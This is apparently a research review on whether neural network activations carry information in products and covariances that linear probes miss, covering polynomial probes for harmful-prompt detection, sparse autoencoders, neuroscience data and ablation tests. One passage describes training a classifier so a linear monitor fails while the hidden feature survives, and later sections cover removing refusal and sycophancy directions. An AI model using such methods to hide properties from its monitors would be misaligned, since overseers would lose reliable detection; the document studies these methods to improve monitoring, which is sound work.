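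The choice of layer also mattered about as much as the products. The table's results for Llama come from layer 16, the better of two candidates. In a wider search, both probes did best on the held-back prompts at layer 12, where the polynomial probe scored 84.78 on the test set, only 0.16 points above the linear probe's 84.62. The linear probe at layer 12 also did better than the polynomial probe at layer 16. Products may therefore recover information at one layer that a linear probe could read at another.

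The paper reports its largest gains, almost 10 percentage points of accuracy, in two categories of harm: private information about individuals, and stereotypes and discrimination. These results come from layer 40 of Gemma, where the polynomial probe's overall gain was 1.64 points of F1. A linear probe at layer 32 would have recovered 1.17 of those points. The test set of 1,700 prompts also has few prompts per category, so the largest of many category differences is probably partly luck.

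The polynomial compares better with the linear probe on other datasets. Oldfield and colleagues took the probes from layer 40 of Gemma and applied them without retraining to ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, about 7% of them toxic. The polynomial caught more toxic prompts than the linear probe (82% compared with 79%) and flagged fewer harmless ones (8% compared with 13%). Changing the linear probe's decision threshold could not produce both improvements. On a set of texts from OpenAI's moderation research, the polynomial caught 90% of the harmful texts, compared with 85% for the linear probe, and flagged 32% of the harmless ones, compared with 33%.

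These results do not single out particular pairs of units. For a prompt that asks how to make a nuclear bomb, the first two degrees of the polynomial gave a score of 18.11, where a score above zero means harmful. The pairs of units that raised this score most contributed 0.005 each, so if the products carry a signal, it is spread across many units.

### Products of averages and averages of products

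Before computing any products, Oldfield and colleagues average the activation vectors of all tokens in the prompt. This order determines what the probe can detect. Take two texts with two tokens each, in a layer with two units:

| Text | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average vector | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| B | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

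In text A the two units are active at the same token, and in text B they are active at different tokens. The covariance of the units within a text is the last column minus the one before it, which is +1 for A and −1 for B. Both texts have the same average vector, (1, 1), so a probe that receives only that vector gives them the same score, whether it is a polynomial of any degree or an MLP.

A polynomial of averages can detect co-activation across texts, meaning whether texts with a high average in one unit also tend to have a high average in another. The small gains on WildGuardMix are therefore weak evidence of how much information mean pooling loses, because every probe in the comparison read vectors that had already been averaged. To recover the covariance within a text, a probe would have to compute (u · x)² at every token and then average the squares. This needs no additional weights,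 but the probe has to run once per token instead of once per text. Graph probing multiplies before it averages, which is one reason its much larger gains don't contradict the small ones on WildGuardMix.

### Subject and verb

Lee and Kondor tested products of activations on subject-verb agreement, which should be hard for a linear probe to detect. In English, a subject and its verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, so agreement has the same structure as the two units that agree or disagree. They used three small Pythia models and a collection of grammatically annotated English sentences.

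They did not multiply the activations directly. They first trained 30 linear probes for simple properties of a word, such as whether it is plural or in the past tense. They applied all 30 to a subject and to a verb, which gives 60 scores per pair, and then trained a second probe to predict agreement from these scores. The rank-1 version of this second probe computes

(u · s + a)(v · s + b) + w · s + c,

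where s is the list of 60 scores. It has fewer than 200 weights, while a full quadratic probe has 1,830 squares and products. The table gives each probe's AUROC on new pairs:

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 probe outperformed the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points. The full quadratic probe can represent everything the rank-1 probe can, but it overfitted, scoring at least 0.995 on its 4,000 training pairs and at most 0.872 on new ones. A researcher who had tried only the full quadratic probe would have underestimated how much products of activations can improve a probe.

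The linear probe probably reaches about 0.74 because singular words are more common than plural ones, even though neither word's number alone determines whether the two agree. If 62% of subjects and verbs are singular and the researchers pair them at random, 73% of the agreeing pairs consist of two singular words, while every disagreeing pair has one singular and one plural word. Counting singular words then gives an AUROC of 0.73 without any product of activations.

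"Rank 1" means different things in the two papers. Oldfield and colleagues found that rank-1 polynomials did not reliably improve on linear probes, but each term in their polynomials is a power of a single weighted sum. Lee and Kondor multiply two different sums. That product is equivalent to a difference of two squares, so it would need rank 2 in Oldfield and colleagues' form.

The gain was also much smaller, about 3 to 9 points over a linear probe, when Lee and Kondor used the models' raw activations instead of the 60 scores. They apparently multiplied each unit of the subject's vector only by the same unit of the verb's vector. The product of two weighted sums involves every pair of units, so the comparison doesn't show how well a low-rank probe would do on raw activations.

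A similar benefit appeared in a safety task. A chatbot's reply is a mistake if it helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the label depends on how the request and the reply combine. Given one score for the request's risk and one for refusal, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.906 and a rank-1 quadratic probe reached 0.976. A developer who already has the two linear monitors can multiply their scores with almost no extra work.

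Third-degree terms added very little in Lee and Kondor's tests on real text, where probes had to find words with three properties at once, such as singular nouns that are the subject of a sentence. For this example, the AUROC in the largest model rose from 0.973 with a linear probe to 0.987 with products of pairs, and stayed at 0.987 with products of three. Such a combination hardly needs products, because a word with all three properties has the highest sum of the three scores. In a separate test with template sentences, the label was whether an odd number of three statements were true. Second-degree probes reached at most 0.68 on this test, and third-degree probes reached at least 0.999. The small gain on real text is therefore specific to the properties that Lee and Kondor chose, and other properties may need third-degree terms.

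### When the probe computes the property itself

In the agreement experiment, Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences, both for pairs that agree and for pairs that don't. This prevents a probe from succeeding merely by recognising which sentence the words came from. Because the model never processed the two words together, neither activation vector can contain information about whether they agree. Each vector contains the grammatical number of its own word, and the probe has to compare the two.

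This illustrates the main objection to expressive probes. If a linear probe works, the property is available in a very simple form. A more complex probe may instead work by combining components that the network represents into a property that the network itself never computes.

Researchers check for one version of this problem with *control tasks*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. They give every word a random label, so that "dog" might always be 1 and "cat" always 0, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in training leads a network to represent these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If adding products raises a probe's accuracy by 5 points on the real property and by 20 on the control task, much of the gain on the real property may also come from memorisation.

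A control task would not reveal that the agreement probe computes agreement itself. The probe has fewer than 200 weights, so it would probably be poor at memorising random labels and would therefore pass. A better check would compare pairs from the same sentence with pairs from different sentences, using some sentences that contain grammatical errors. If the probe works equally well on both kinds of pair, there is no evidence that the model has stored anything about agreement beyond whether each word is singular or plural.

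Another concern is that a larger probe may do better simply because it is larger. Oldfield and colleagues compared their polynomials with MLPs of the same size, and the polynomials did slightly better on all four models, by 0.09 to 0.71 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from nonlinearity in general, and little of it from products in particular. The linear probe had about 5,400 weights, compared with 1.4 million for the polynomials and MLPs. It can be enlarged only by giving it more inputs, for example by letting it read several layers at once.

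The number of weights is also a poor measure of what a probe can learn. On five combinations of grammatical properties in Pythia-70M, Lee and Kondor's rank-1 probe averaged an AUROC of 0.985. An MLP with a similar number of weights averaged 0.848, and its results varied widely.

Researchers sometimes need a nonlinear probe because they have chosen a different variable from the one the network uses. Othello-GPT is a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white, but only with nonlinear probes. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes work if the labels are instead "empty", "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. If we write whether a piece belongs to that player as 1 or −1, and do the same for the player's colour, the piece's colour is the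 product of the two. The nonlinear probes had apparently computed that product from variables that the model represented linearly.

This supports a general defence of linear probes. Perhaps networks store their own variables linearly, and a property needs a quadratic probe only if researchers define it as a combination of those variables. Agreement and Othello colours both fit this account.

### A feature in the size of a projection

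A small text classifier is a counterexample to that account, although an artificial one. It comes from a puzzle for people learning about AI safety, whose designers presumably made sure that one feature would be hard to find. The classifier turns a text into a mean-pooled vector, passes it through several ReLU layers, and gives eight yes-or-no answers, such as whether the text mentions food, a person or a country. Each answer is right more than 95% of the time.

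One solver examined a hidden layer with 64 units. For seven of the eight features, a linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country" it had 0.487, no better than chance, while a small MLP reached 0.987. The solver then narrowed down the explanation in several steps:

1. "Country" was not a simple combination of two other features. Of 63 combinations, such as "food or person" and "food but not person, or the reverse", the best matched the country label in 51% of texts.
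2. Activation vectors were shorter for texts that mention a country. The length alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, so distance from the centre mattered, but not equally in all directions.
3. A quadratic probe on the eight directions in which the activations varied most reached 0.973. Such a probe can draw a curved boundary, for example one that separates the inside of an ellipse from the outside.
4. The weights of a quadratic probe form a matrix, and the matrix's eigenvectors are the axes of that boundary. One axis had more than three times the weight of any other, and this axis alone gave 0.944.
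5. That axis pointed in nearly the same direction as the linear probe for food, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The square of the food probe's projection predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

The classifier stored two features along one direction. A text's projection onto this direction is positive if the text mentions food and close to zero if it mentions a country. For example, among texts with projections of −3, −0.5, 0.5 and 3, the last two mention food and the middle two mention a country. All four combinations of food and country were about equally common in the data, so the classifier was not relying on a correlation between them.

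This is a variance code across texts. The objection that the probe computes the property itself is weak here, because the network has to output "country" as one of its eight answers and so must recover it in a later layer. The example also suggests a check that takes little compute. Researchers who already have 30 linear probes can compute the 465 squares and products of their scores and test whether any of them predicts a property that seemed to be missing. But this can only find features that lie along directions the existing probes already cover.

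The solver also trained a new classifier to hide the feature. During training, a linear probe was fitted to read "country" from a two-dimensional part of a hidden layer, while the network was trained to make that probe fail and still give all eight answers correctly. Afterwards, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.52 and an MLP 0.97, and the classifier's accuracy on "country" was still about 95%. The texts that mention a country had split into two clusters with the other texts between them, an arrangement that nobody had specified. Training a model to satisfy a linear monitor could therefore leave the unwanted property in the model in a form that the monitor doesn't detect.

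### Products in a sparse autoencoder

Researchers often don't know in advance which properties to look for, so they also use methods that need no labels. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder calculates how active each of thousands of *features* is and sets all but the most active to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining feature's activity by that feature's fixed direction and adds the results. Researchers then try to interpret each feature from the texts that activate it.

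Because the decoder only adds, the effect of one feature can't depend on which others are active. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) changes this by adding products of two and three features to the decoder. If a "star" feature has an activity of 2 and a "coffee" feature an activity of 3, an ordinary decoder adds 2 times the star direction and 3 times the coffee direction. PolySAE also adds 6 times a direction for the pair, which in one of the paper's examples corresponds to Starbucks. The dictionary has 16,384 features, which make more than 134 million pairs, so the decoder combines the features into a small number of weighted sums and multiplies those. For GPT-2, this increases the number of weights by about 3%.

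If features that are active together have effects that sums can't capture, adding products should make the reconstruction more accurate. Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE, which uses products, with ordinary sparse autoencoders on four language models, using three methods of selecting the active features. PolySAE's reconstruction error was lower in three of the twelve comparisons, the same in two and higher in seven, and all the differences were small.

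However, the features themselves became better detectors. For each class in six text-classification datasets, the researchers used as a probe the one feature whose average activation differed most between that class and the rest. The average F1 was about 8 points higher with PolySAE. The gain was 11 to 12 points for GPT-2 but only about 3 for Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the four models.

The encoder has no product terms, and each probe reads the activity of a single feature, so no products enter the classification. This result is therefore not evidence for a combinatorial code. The product terms in the decoder plausibly account for some effects of context, which leaves each feature more focused on one meaning. When probes read five features, the advantage shrinks to between 2 and 5 points for GPT-2, and in one of the Gemma comparisons the ordinary autoencoder is ahead by 7 points.

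Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the strongest products simply belong to features that are often active together. The strength of a pair's product term had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often both features were active at the same token, compared with 0.82 for the covariances of an ordinary autoencoder's features. A correlation matrix thus mostly measures how often two features occur together, rather than what their combination means. The 0.06 figure needs some caution, though, because all pairs share the same few weighted sums. Even pairs that never occur together therefore have a product term, and training has little reason to give such terms any particular strength.

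### How much linear probes already read

Linear probes remain hard to beat for many single properties. Lee and Kondor trained a linear probe and a full quadratic probe to tell singular from plural words in Pythia-70M. The linear probe had 513 weights, trained in 38 seconds and reached a balanced accuracy of 91.9%. The quadratic probe had 131,841 weights, took 44 minutes and reached 91.7%. Products of activations did help in their tests of agreement between two words.

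Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found in *Fresh in Memory* that a model's activations also linearly encode when it learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced the names with made-up ones so that the model could not recognise anyone. They divided the people into six groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. Then they recorded its activations on new questions about each person.

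When the researchers projected the average activations of the six groups onto a plane, the averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. One axis of the plane was the difference between the averages of the first and last groups, which is the direction of a difference-in-means probe. A logistic regression could tell people in the first group from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people who were not in its training data. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels, used a model without this training, or trained the model on all groups mixed together.

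A signal like this could have a trivial cause, such as stronger activations for recently learned names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in a model they had trained on two groups. For every activation vector, they calculated six statistics: its length, its largest value and four *moments*, which describe the average, spread and shape of the distribution of its values. They discarded examples until both groups had the same mix of these statistics, then trained new probes on the rest. For comparison, they trained other probes after discarding the same number of examples at random. Matching the statistics reduced accuracy more than random removal did at only about two of the last ten token positions. Matching the groups on measures of the model's confidence in its next token affected the same two positions, but more strongly.

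The linear signal therefore depends mostly on which units are active, not on how active the layer is overall. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) agree in all six statistics, but a linear probe can easily tell them apart. This is good evidence that simply comparing averages can find a subtle property that nobody deliberately put into the model.

This result is weaker evidence that averages are enough. The matched statistics describe the values within one vector, so they don't include how much a unit varies between texts or which units vary together. Matching them cannot show whether using products of activations would raise the accuracy above 90%. To find out, researchers would have to train a low-rank quadratic probe on the same activations, and a second one that multiplies activations at each token before averaging.

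## Tests of whether the information is used

A probe on products of activations can show that co-activation predicts a property, but the network may never use that relation, because activations also reflect relations in the data. Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, and it computes its output from each number separately. A quadratic probe can exploit the curve in the activations, although none of the model's computations depend on it. Similarly, if a language model has units for "Paris" and "France", they will often be active in the same texts because writers mention the city and the country together.

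A probe may also decode by-products of computation that the next layer doesn't use. Suppose a layer approximates x² with ten ReLU units, and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them. The units' activations can vary in nine other directions without changing that sum, and a probe may be able to decode x from that variation.

To find out what information a network uses, researchers have to change its activity and observe the effect. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) did this by removing groups of units from four image-recognition networks. Removing the units that probes ranked as most informative caused damage only in some cases, and the damage was small. A combination of a unit's selectivity and its average activity predicted the damage better. Setting a unit to zero is a bigger change if the unit is usually very active, so this kind of test is itself sensitive to average activity.

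### Correlations and an animal's choices

Koren and Panzeri (2026), in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, review recordings from mouse cortex in which noise correlations reduced the information about the stimulus, yet were stronger on trials where the mice chose correctly. This contradicts what we would expect if an animal's brain used all the information in a population of neurons, since correlations that reduce this information should then make its choices worse.

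In one of these experiments, mice in a virtual maze had to turn according to where a sound came from. The researchers recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in turning sensory evidence into decisions. A linear decoder that used the population's activity at two moments identified the correct side on about 60% of trials. Shuffling the trials, which removes noise correlations, raised its accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. But the correlations also made the activity more consistent, meaning that it more often indicated the same side at both moments.

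The researchers then predicted each choice from the decoded side and from whether the two moments agreed. When they agreed, the mouse was more likely to choose the decoded side, whether or not that side was correct. This held among trials with similar decoder confidence, and after the researchers accounted for how the mouse was running. But the effect was small. Leaving agreement out of the model reduced the share of the variation in choices that it explained by only 0.8 percentage points.

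Other recordings conflict on whether noise correlations rise or fall as performance improves. *Noise correlations in V4 area correlate with behavioral performance in visual discrimination* (Koren, Lochmann and colleagues, 2016) also found higher correlations on correct trials, in monkeys trained to judge whether two successive images were the same or rotated. But the journal's reviewers of *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability* call the opposite result, that noise correlations fall as performance improves, highly robust. Another analysis, which covered several tasks and brain areas, found that changes in the average correlation had negligible or inconsistent effects on performance. The distance between the average responses to different conditions mattered instead, as did how much the population varied along the direction between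 them.

These studies measure correlations but don't manipulate them. Attention or alertness could change both the correlations and the animal's accuracy, and these effects could differ between tasks.

### Encoding against transmission

Koren and Panzeri explain the mouse results by distinguishing the information a population encodes from the information it passes on. A neuron adds up its inputs over only a few milliseconds, so spikes that arrive together are more likely to make it fire.

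Suppose a neuron fires only if both of its inputs spike in the same short window. Each input spikes in 20% of windows when the stimulus is weak and in 40% when it is strong, and the two stimuli are equally common. The information per window is then:

| Inputs | Information in the two inputs | Information in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.068 bits | 0.031 bits |
| Always spike together | 0.035 bits | 0.035 bits |

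The correlation halves the information in the inputs because the second input only repeats the first. The output still carries slightly more information because every input spike contributes to it. In a mathematical model that Koren and Panzeri describe, a neuron transmits the most information at intermediate correlations, roughly as strong as those in cortex. They suggest that areas involved in decisions may have stronger correlations than sensory areas because transmission matters more there.

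Other evidence suggests that brains don't use everything a decoder can read. If an animal used sensory information optimally, the boundary in population activity that best separates its choices would match the one that best separates the stimuli. Several studies have found that the two boundaries differ, and that only a small part of the sensory information in a population affects the choice. Estimates of how much information goes unused vary widely. In one study of mouse visual cortex, a decoder could detect differences in orientation 100 times smaller than the mice could, but another study found that the information levelled off near what the mice achieved.

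None of this shows that the brain reads a signal from covariances. In the table, the stimulus changes how often each input spikes, which is a rate code, and the correlation affects only how well this signal gets through. *Dynamic patterns of correlated activity in the prefrontal cortex encode information* also distinguishes correlations that strengthen a signal carried by activity levels from correlations that carry additional information.

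Researchers can test whether animals are sensitive to synchrony with *optogenetics*, which uses light to activate chosen neurons. In one experiment, mice learned to report the activation of about 30 neurons in the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smells. Activating the neurons more synchronously had a larger effect on the mice's reports, although each neuron fired about as much as before. But *Cortical neural populations can guide behavior by integrating inputs linearly* (Histed and Maunsell, 2014) found that synchrony made no difference in mice that were also trained to report activated neurons.

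The timing of activity can matter even if a weighted sum describes its effect. *Manipulating synthetic optogenetic odors reveals the coding logic of olfactory perception* (Moroni, 2020) reports that mice learned to recognise artificial odours made of activated spots in the olfactory bulb. Spots activated earlier contributed more, but the contributions added up. A weighted sum with time-dependent weights could therefore predict recognition without multiplying the activity of different spots together.

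These experiments used artificial activity with no real stimulus. A direct test of a covariance code, such as the location-dependent correlations in prefrontal cortex, would be to change which neurons fire together while a monkey remembers a location, without changing their firing rates, and check whether the monkey looks somewhere else.

### Removing highly connected units

Such tests are much easier in language models. Zheng and colleagues, who used correlations to predict perplexity, also tested whether Qwen2.5 models depend on their most correlated units. They defined a unit's *degree* as its total correlation with all other units in the layer, and called the units with the highest degree *hubs*. They then set 1% of the units in a middle layer (about 51 in the largest model) to zero at every token and measured accuracy on MMLU, a collection of four-option questions on many subjects.

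Removing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the most active units lowered it by at least 20%, and removing the hubs did the most damage in all five models:

| Model size (parameters) | Drop after removing hubs | Starting accuracy from which this drop leaves 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 45.4% | 46% |
| 1.5 billion | 57.5% | 59% |
| 3 billion | 61.6% | 65% |
| 7 billion | 66.6% | 75% |
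| 14 billion | 69.8% | 83% |

The drops appear to be relative to the starting accuracy. In a separate test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the quarter of units with the lowest degree reduced accuracy by 11.73%, to just over 51%. If that drop is relative, the model started at about 58%, and removing its hubs reduced accuracy to about 25%, the same as guessing. If the drops were in percentage points, removing the hubs would have reduced accuracy to around 5%, far below guessing.

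The last column suggests that all five models may have ended near 25%. If so, accuracy fell further in the bigger models only because it started higher, and the figures don't show that bigger models depend more on hubs. Models reduced to guessing would also have lost far more than any particular piece of information.

Degree is still a useful measure of a unit's importance. Zheng and colleagues removed a quarter of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's units. Its accuracy was over 51% when they removed the units with the lowest degree, compared with 30% when they used WANDA, an established pruning method. Changing the activity of hubs in vision-language models also substantially changes the models' answers, according to He and colleagues.

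Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models actively use the structure of their correlations. However, setting a unit to zero removes its average, variance and correlations together. Later layers may depend on the unit's average value, for example, and units with this role may simply tend to have a high degree. Comparing hubs with the most active units doesn't rule this out, because the two groups can also differ in variance and in how heavily later layers weight them.

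The hubs also barely depend on the text. Zheng and colleagues identified the 50 units with the highest degree in an average over many texts, and nearly 40 of them were hubs in every text. Their probe predicted perplexity from how the correlations differed from text to text. Removing units that are hubs in every text does not test whether the model uses those differences.

### Changing covariances while holding means fixed

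Gentler edits keep more of a unit's statistics:

| Edit to one unit | Average over the text | Variance | Correlations with other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | lost | lost | lost |
| Set to its average | kept | lost | lost |
| Shuffle its values across tokens | kept | kept | lost, except by chance |

Even shuffling does not isolate co-activation. If a unit indicates that the current word is plural, shuffling moves this signal to the wrong words. Losing this rate code at single tokens may worsen the model's answers even if the model never compares the unit with any other.

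A better test would change the covariance in a way that should switch the model's answer. For the two units that agree in class A and disagree in class B, with the same averages in both classes, we can replace the second unit's value x₂ with 2μ₂ − x₂, where μ₂ is its average. This reflects x₂ about its average, which flips the sign of the covariance in each class but leaves the averages and variances unchanged. If the model uses the covariance, it should now treat examples of class A as class B and vice versa.

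Reflecting both units is a control. It changes each example more than reflecting one unit does, but it leaves the covariance unchanged because the two sign changes cancel. If reflecting one unit switches the model's answers and reflecting both does not, the model uses the relation between the units. If the two edits do similar damage, the model probably uses the units separately.

For a whole layer, researchers can give examples of class A the covariance of class B with the edit

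x → μ_A + T(x − μ_A), where TΣ_ATᵀ = Σ_B.

Many matrices T satisfy this equation. The one that moves the activations least corresponds to the Bures–Wasserstein distance that Hara and colleagues used to compare texts. A suitable control is an edit of similar size that leaves Σ_A unchanged.

The edited vectors in this test may be unlike any the network normally produces. For example, the output of a ReLU is never negative, but its reflection can be. The result also depends on the labels. In the earlier example of edges with either polarity, a reflection leaves the average over all edges unchanged but reverses the average for each polarity.

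### Steering, erasure and the order of learning

Ordinary *steering* adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding μ_B − μ_A moves the average of class A to that of class B and leaves the covariance alone. In *Representation Surgery* (2024), Singh, Ravfogel and other researchers derived an edit that matches both:

x → μ_B + T(x − μ_A).

They used it to make a language model's text less toxic, among other tasks. This edit also moves the average, so its success alone does not show that changing the covariance helped. Comparing it with ordinary steering is more informative, since the two differ only in T. Even then, matching the covariance might help only because it makes the edited vectors more typical of class B, so that later layers receive inputs closer to those they usually process.

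Erasure edits activations so that a given kind of probe can't distinguish two classes. For linear probes, it is enough to make the class averages equal, and applying the same linear edit to every example can do this by removing one direction. For quadratic probes, the edit must also make the covariances equal, which can be far more destructive. If every unit has a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 2 in class B, any direction that survives a linear edit still has twice the spread in class B, so the edit would have to delete everything.

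An edit that depends on the label avoids this by halving every deviation in class B and leaving class A unchanged. If it changes the model's behaviour much more than an equally large edit that preserves the covariances, that is evidence that the model uses the covariances. But researchers can apply it only to examples whose class they already know. It can also leave or create differences in higher-order statistics, so a model that behaves as before may be using those.

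In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose and other researchers changed the low-order statistics (means and covariances) of input images in one class to match those of another. Early in training, networks classified the edited images as the other class. The researchers also created artificial data that shared only low-order statistics with the real data. Networks learned to classify these data early in training but later lost that ability. This suggests that networks first learn to use means, then covariances, and later depend on more complicated structure.

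The researchers found signs of the same order in language models. They proved that the frequencies of single tokens and of short token sequences correspond to moments of the tokens' embedding vectors. A model that has learned which words tend to follow each other has therefore learned a kind of covariance in its input. But its middle layers may already have converted this covariance into mean activations, since Fischer and colleagues showed that a nonlinearity applied after a suitable weighted sum can do so. A model can therefore learn to use covariances in its input even if the mean activations one layer later contain all the information a probe needs.

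### Detecting, steering and silencing

Mean-activation probes also need tests of use. A difference in means can identify a behaviour without being what causes it. In 2026 a researcher compared three uses of a probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, in several language models. One use is to detect the behaviour from the score w · h, where h is the activation vector. The next is to steer, by subtracting a multiple of w from h. The last is to *silence* the behaviour by removing the direction entirely:

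h → h − (w · h)w.

If the behaviour depends on this direction, removing it should make the behaviour less common. The researcher did this at every token, for refusals and for sycophancy, with directions from a difference in means and from logistic regression:

| Model and behaviour | Remove difference in means | Remove logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | less refusal | less refusal |
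| Gemma 2, refusal | refusal up by 3 points | less refusal |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | less sycophancy | no effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | no silencing | no silencing at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

Detection AUROCs were at least 0.91, except for the difference in means for Mistral, which was at chance (0.49). Steering also worked, but neither detection nor steering results predicted whether removing the direction would stop the behaviour.

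The researcher attributes the failures of the difference in means to unequal class covariances and to a property, such as formality or length, that varies within each class and also differs between them. Such a property is a plausible cause, but the covariances don't have to be unequal. Suppose a model bases its refusals on unit A, while unit B follows the length of the prompt. Refused prompts average 1 higher in unit A and, because they happen to be longer, 3 higher in unit B. In both classes, unit A has a variance of 1, unit B has a variance of 9, and the units don't covary.

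The difference in means is (1, 3), which points mostly along the length unit. For a harmful request of ordinary length, removing this direction leaves 90% of the signal in unit A, so the model will probably still refuse. Removing the covariance-corrected direction, (1, ⅓), leaves only 10%. Steering along (1, 3) can still work, because a large enough push also changes unit A.

The researcher's own correction similarly removes the direction in which activations vary most within the classes, then calculates a new difference in means. For Gemma, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.54 with the old one, and removing it lowered refusals by 17 percentage points. This is evidence for a confounding property but not for a covariance code, because the corrected direction is still a difference between two means.

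The explanation doesn't cover sycophancy in Llama 3, where the correction changed nothing and only logistic regression failed. The earlier example, in which unit A carries a signal plus a disturbance and unit B carries only the disturbance, suggests a reason. Logistic regression detects the signal by subtracting B from A, but if the model reads only unit A, removing this direction leaves half of the signal there. The difference in means points along unit A, so removing it removes the whole signal. A direction that is better for detecting a signal can therefore be worse for removing it, again without any difference in covariance.

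The researcher proposes using the original direction if its cosine similarity with the corrected one is at least 0.80, using the corrected one otherwise, and then checking whether removing the chosen direction silences the behaviour. In 22 tests, this procedure found all 17 directions that could silence a behaviour and flagged the other five cases. But the researcher chose the threshold from the same results, so it needs testing on other models and behaviours. The check also needs repeating during training, because a feature's effect on the model's behaviour often shifted during post-training, as Anthropic noted in its report on Claude Mythos Preview.

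Removing the difference in means makes the two class averages exactly equal on the data used to calculate them. By the equal-means theorem, no linear probe trained on the edited activations can then beat a constant prediction. If the model still refuses the same requests, it must be getting the information in some other way, possibly from covariance.

This could happen in several ordinary ways. The averages may still differ at other tokens, or later layers may rebuild the signal from parts of the model that the edit did not reach. Setting a component to zero can also push it in the wrong direction. If it averages −4 for requests that the model refuses and −8 for those it answers, zero is further towards refusal than either average.

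But the model could also be using the covariance. To check, researchers could set the component at every token to that position's average for answered requests, instead of to zero, and then train a quadratic probe on the edited activations. If the probe still detects refusals, they could equalise the covariances as well and see whether the refusals stop.
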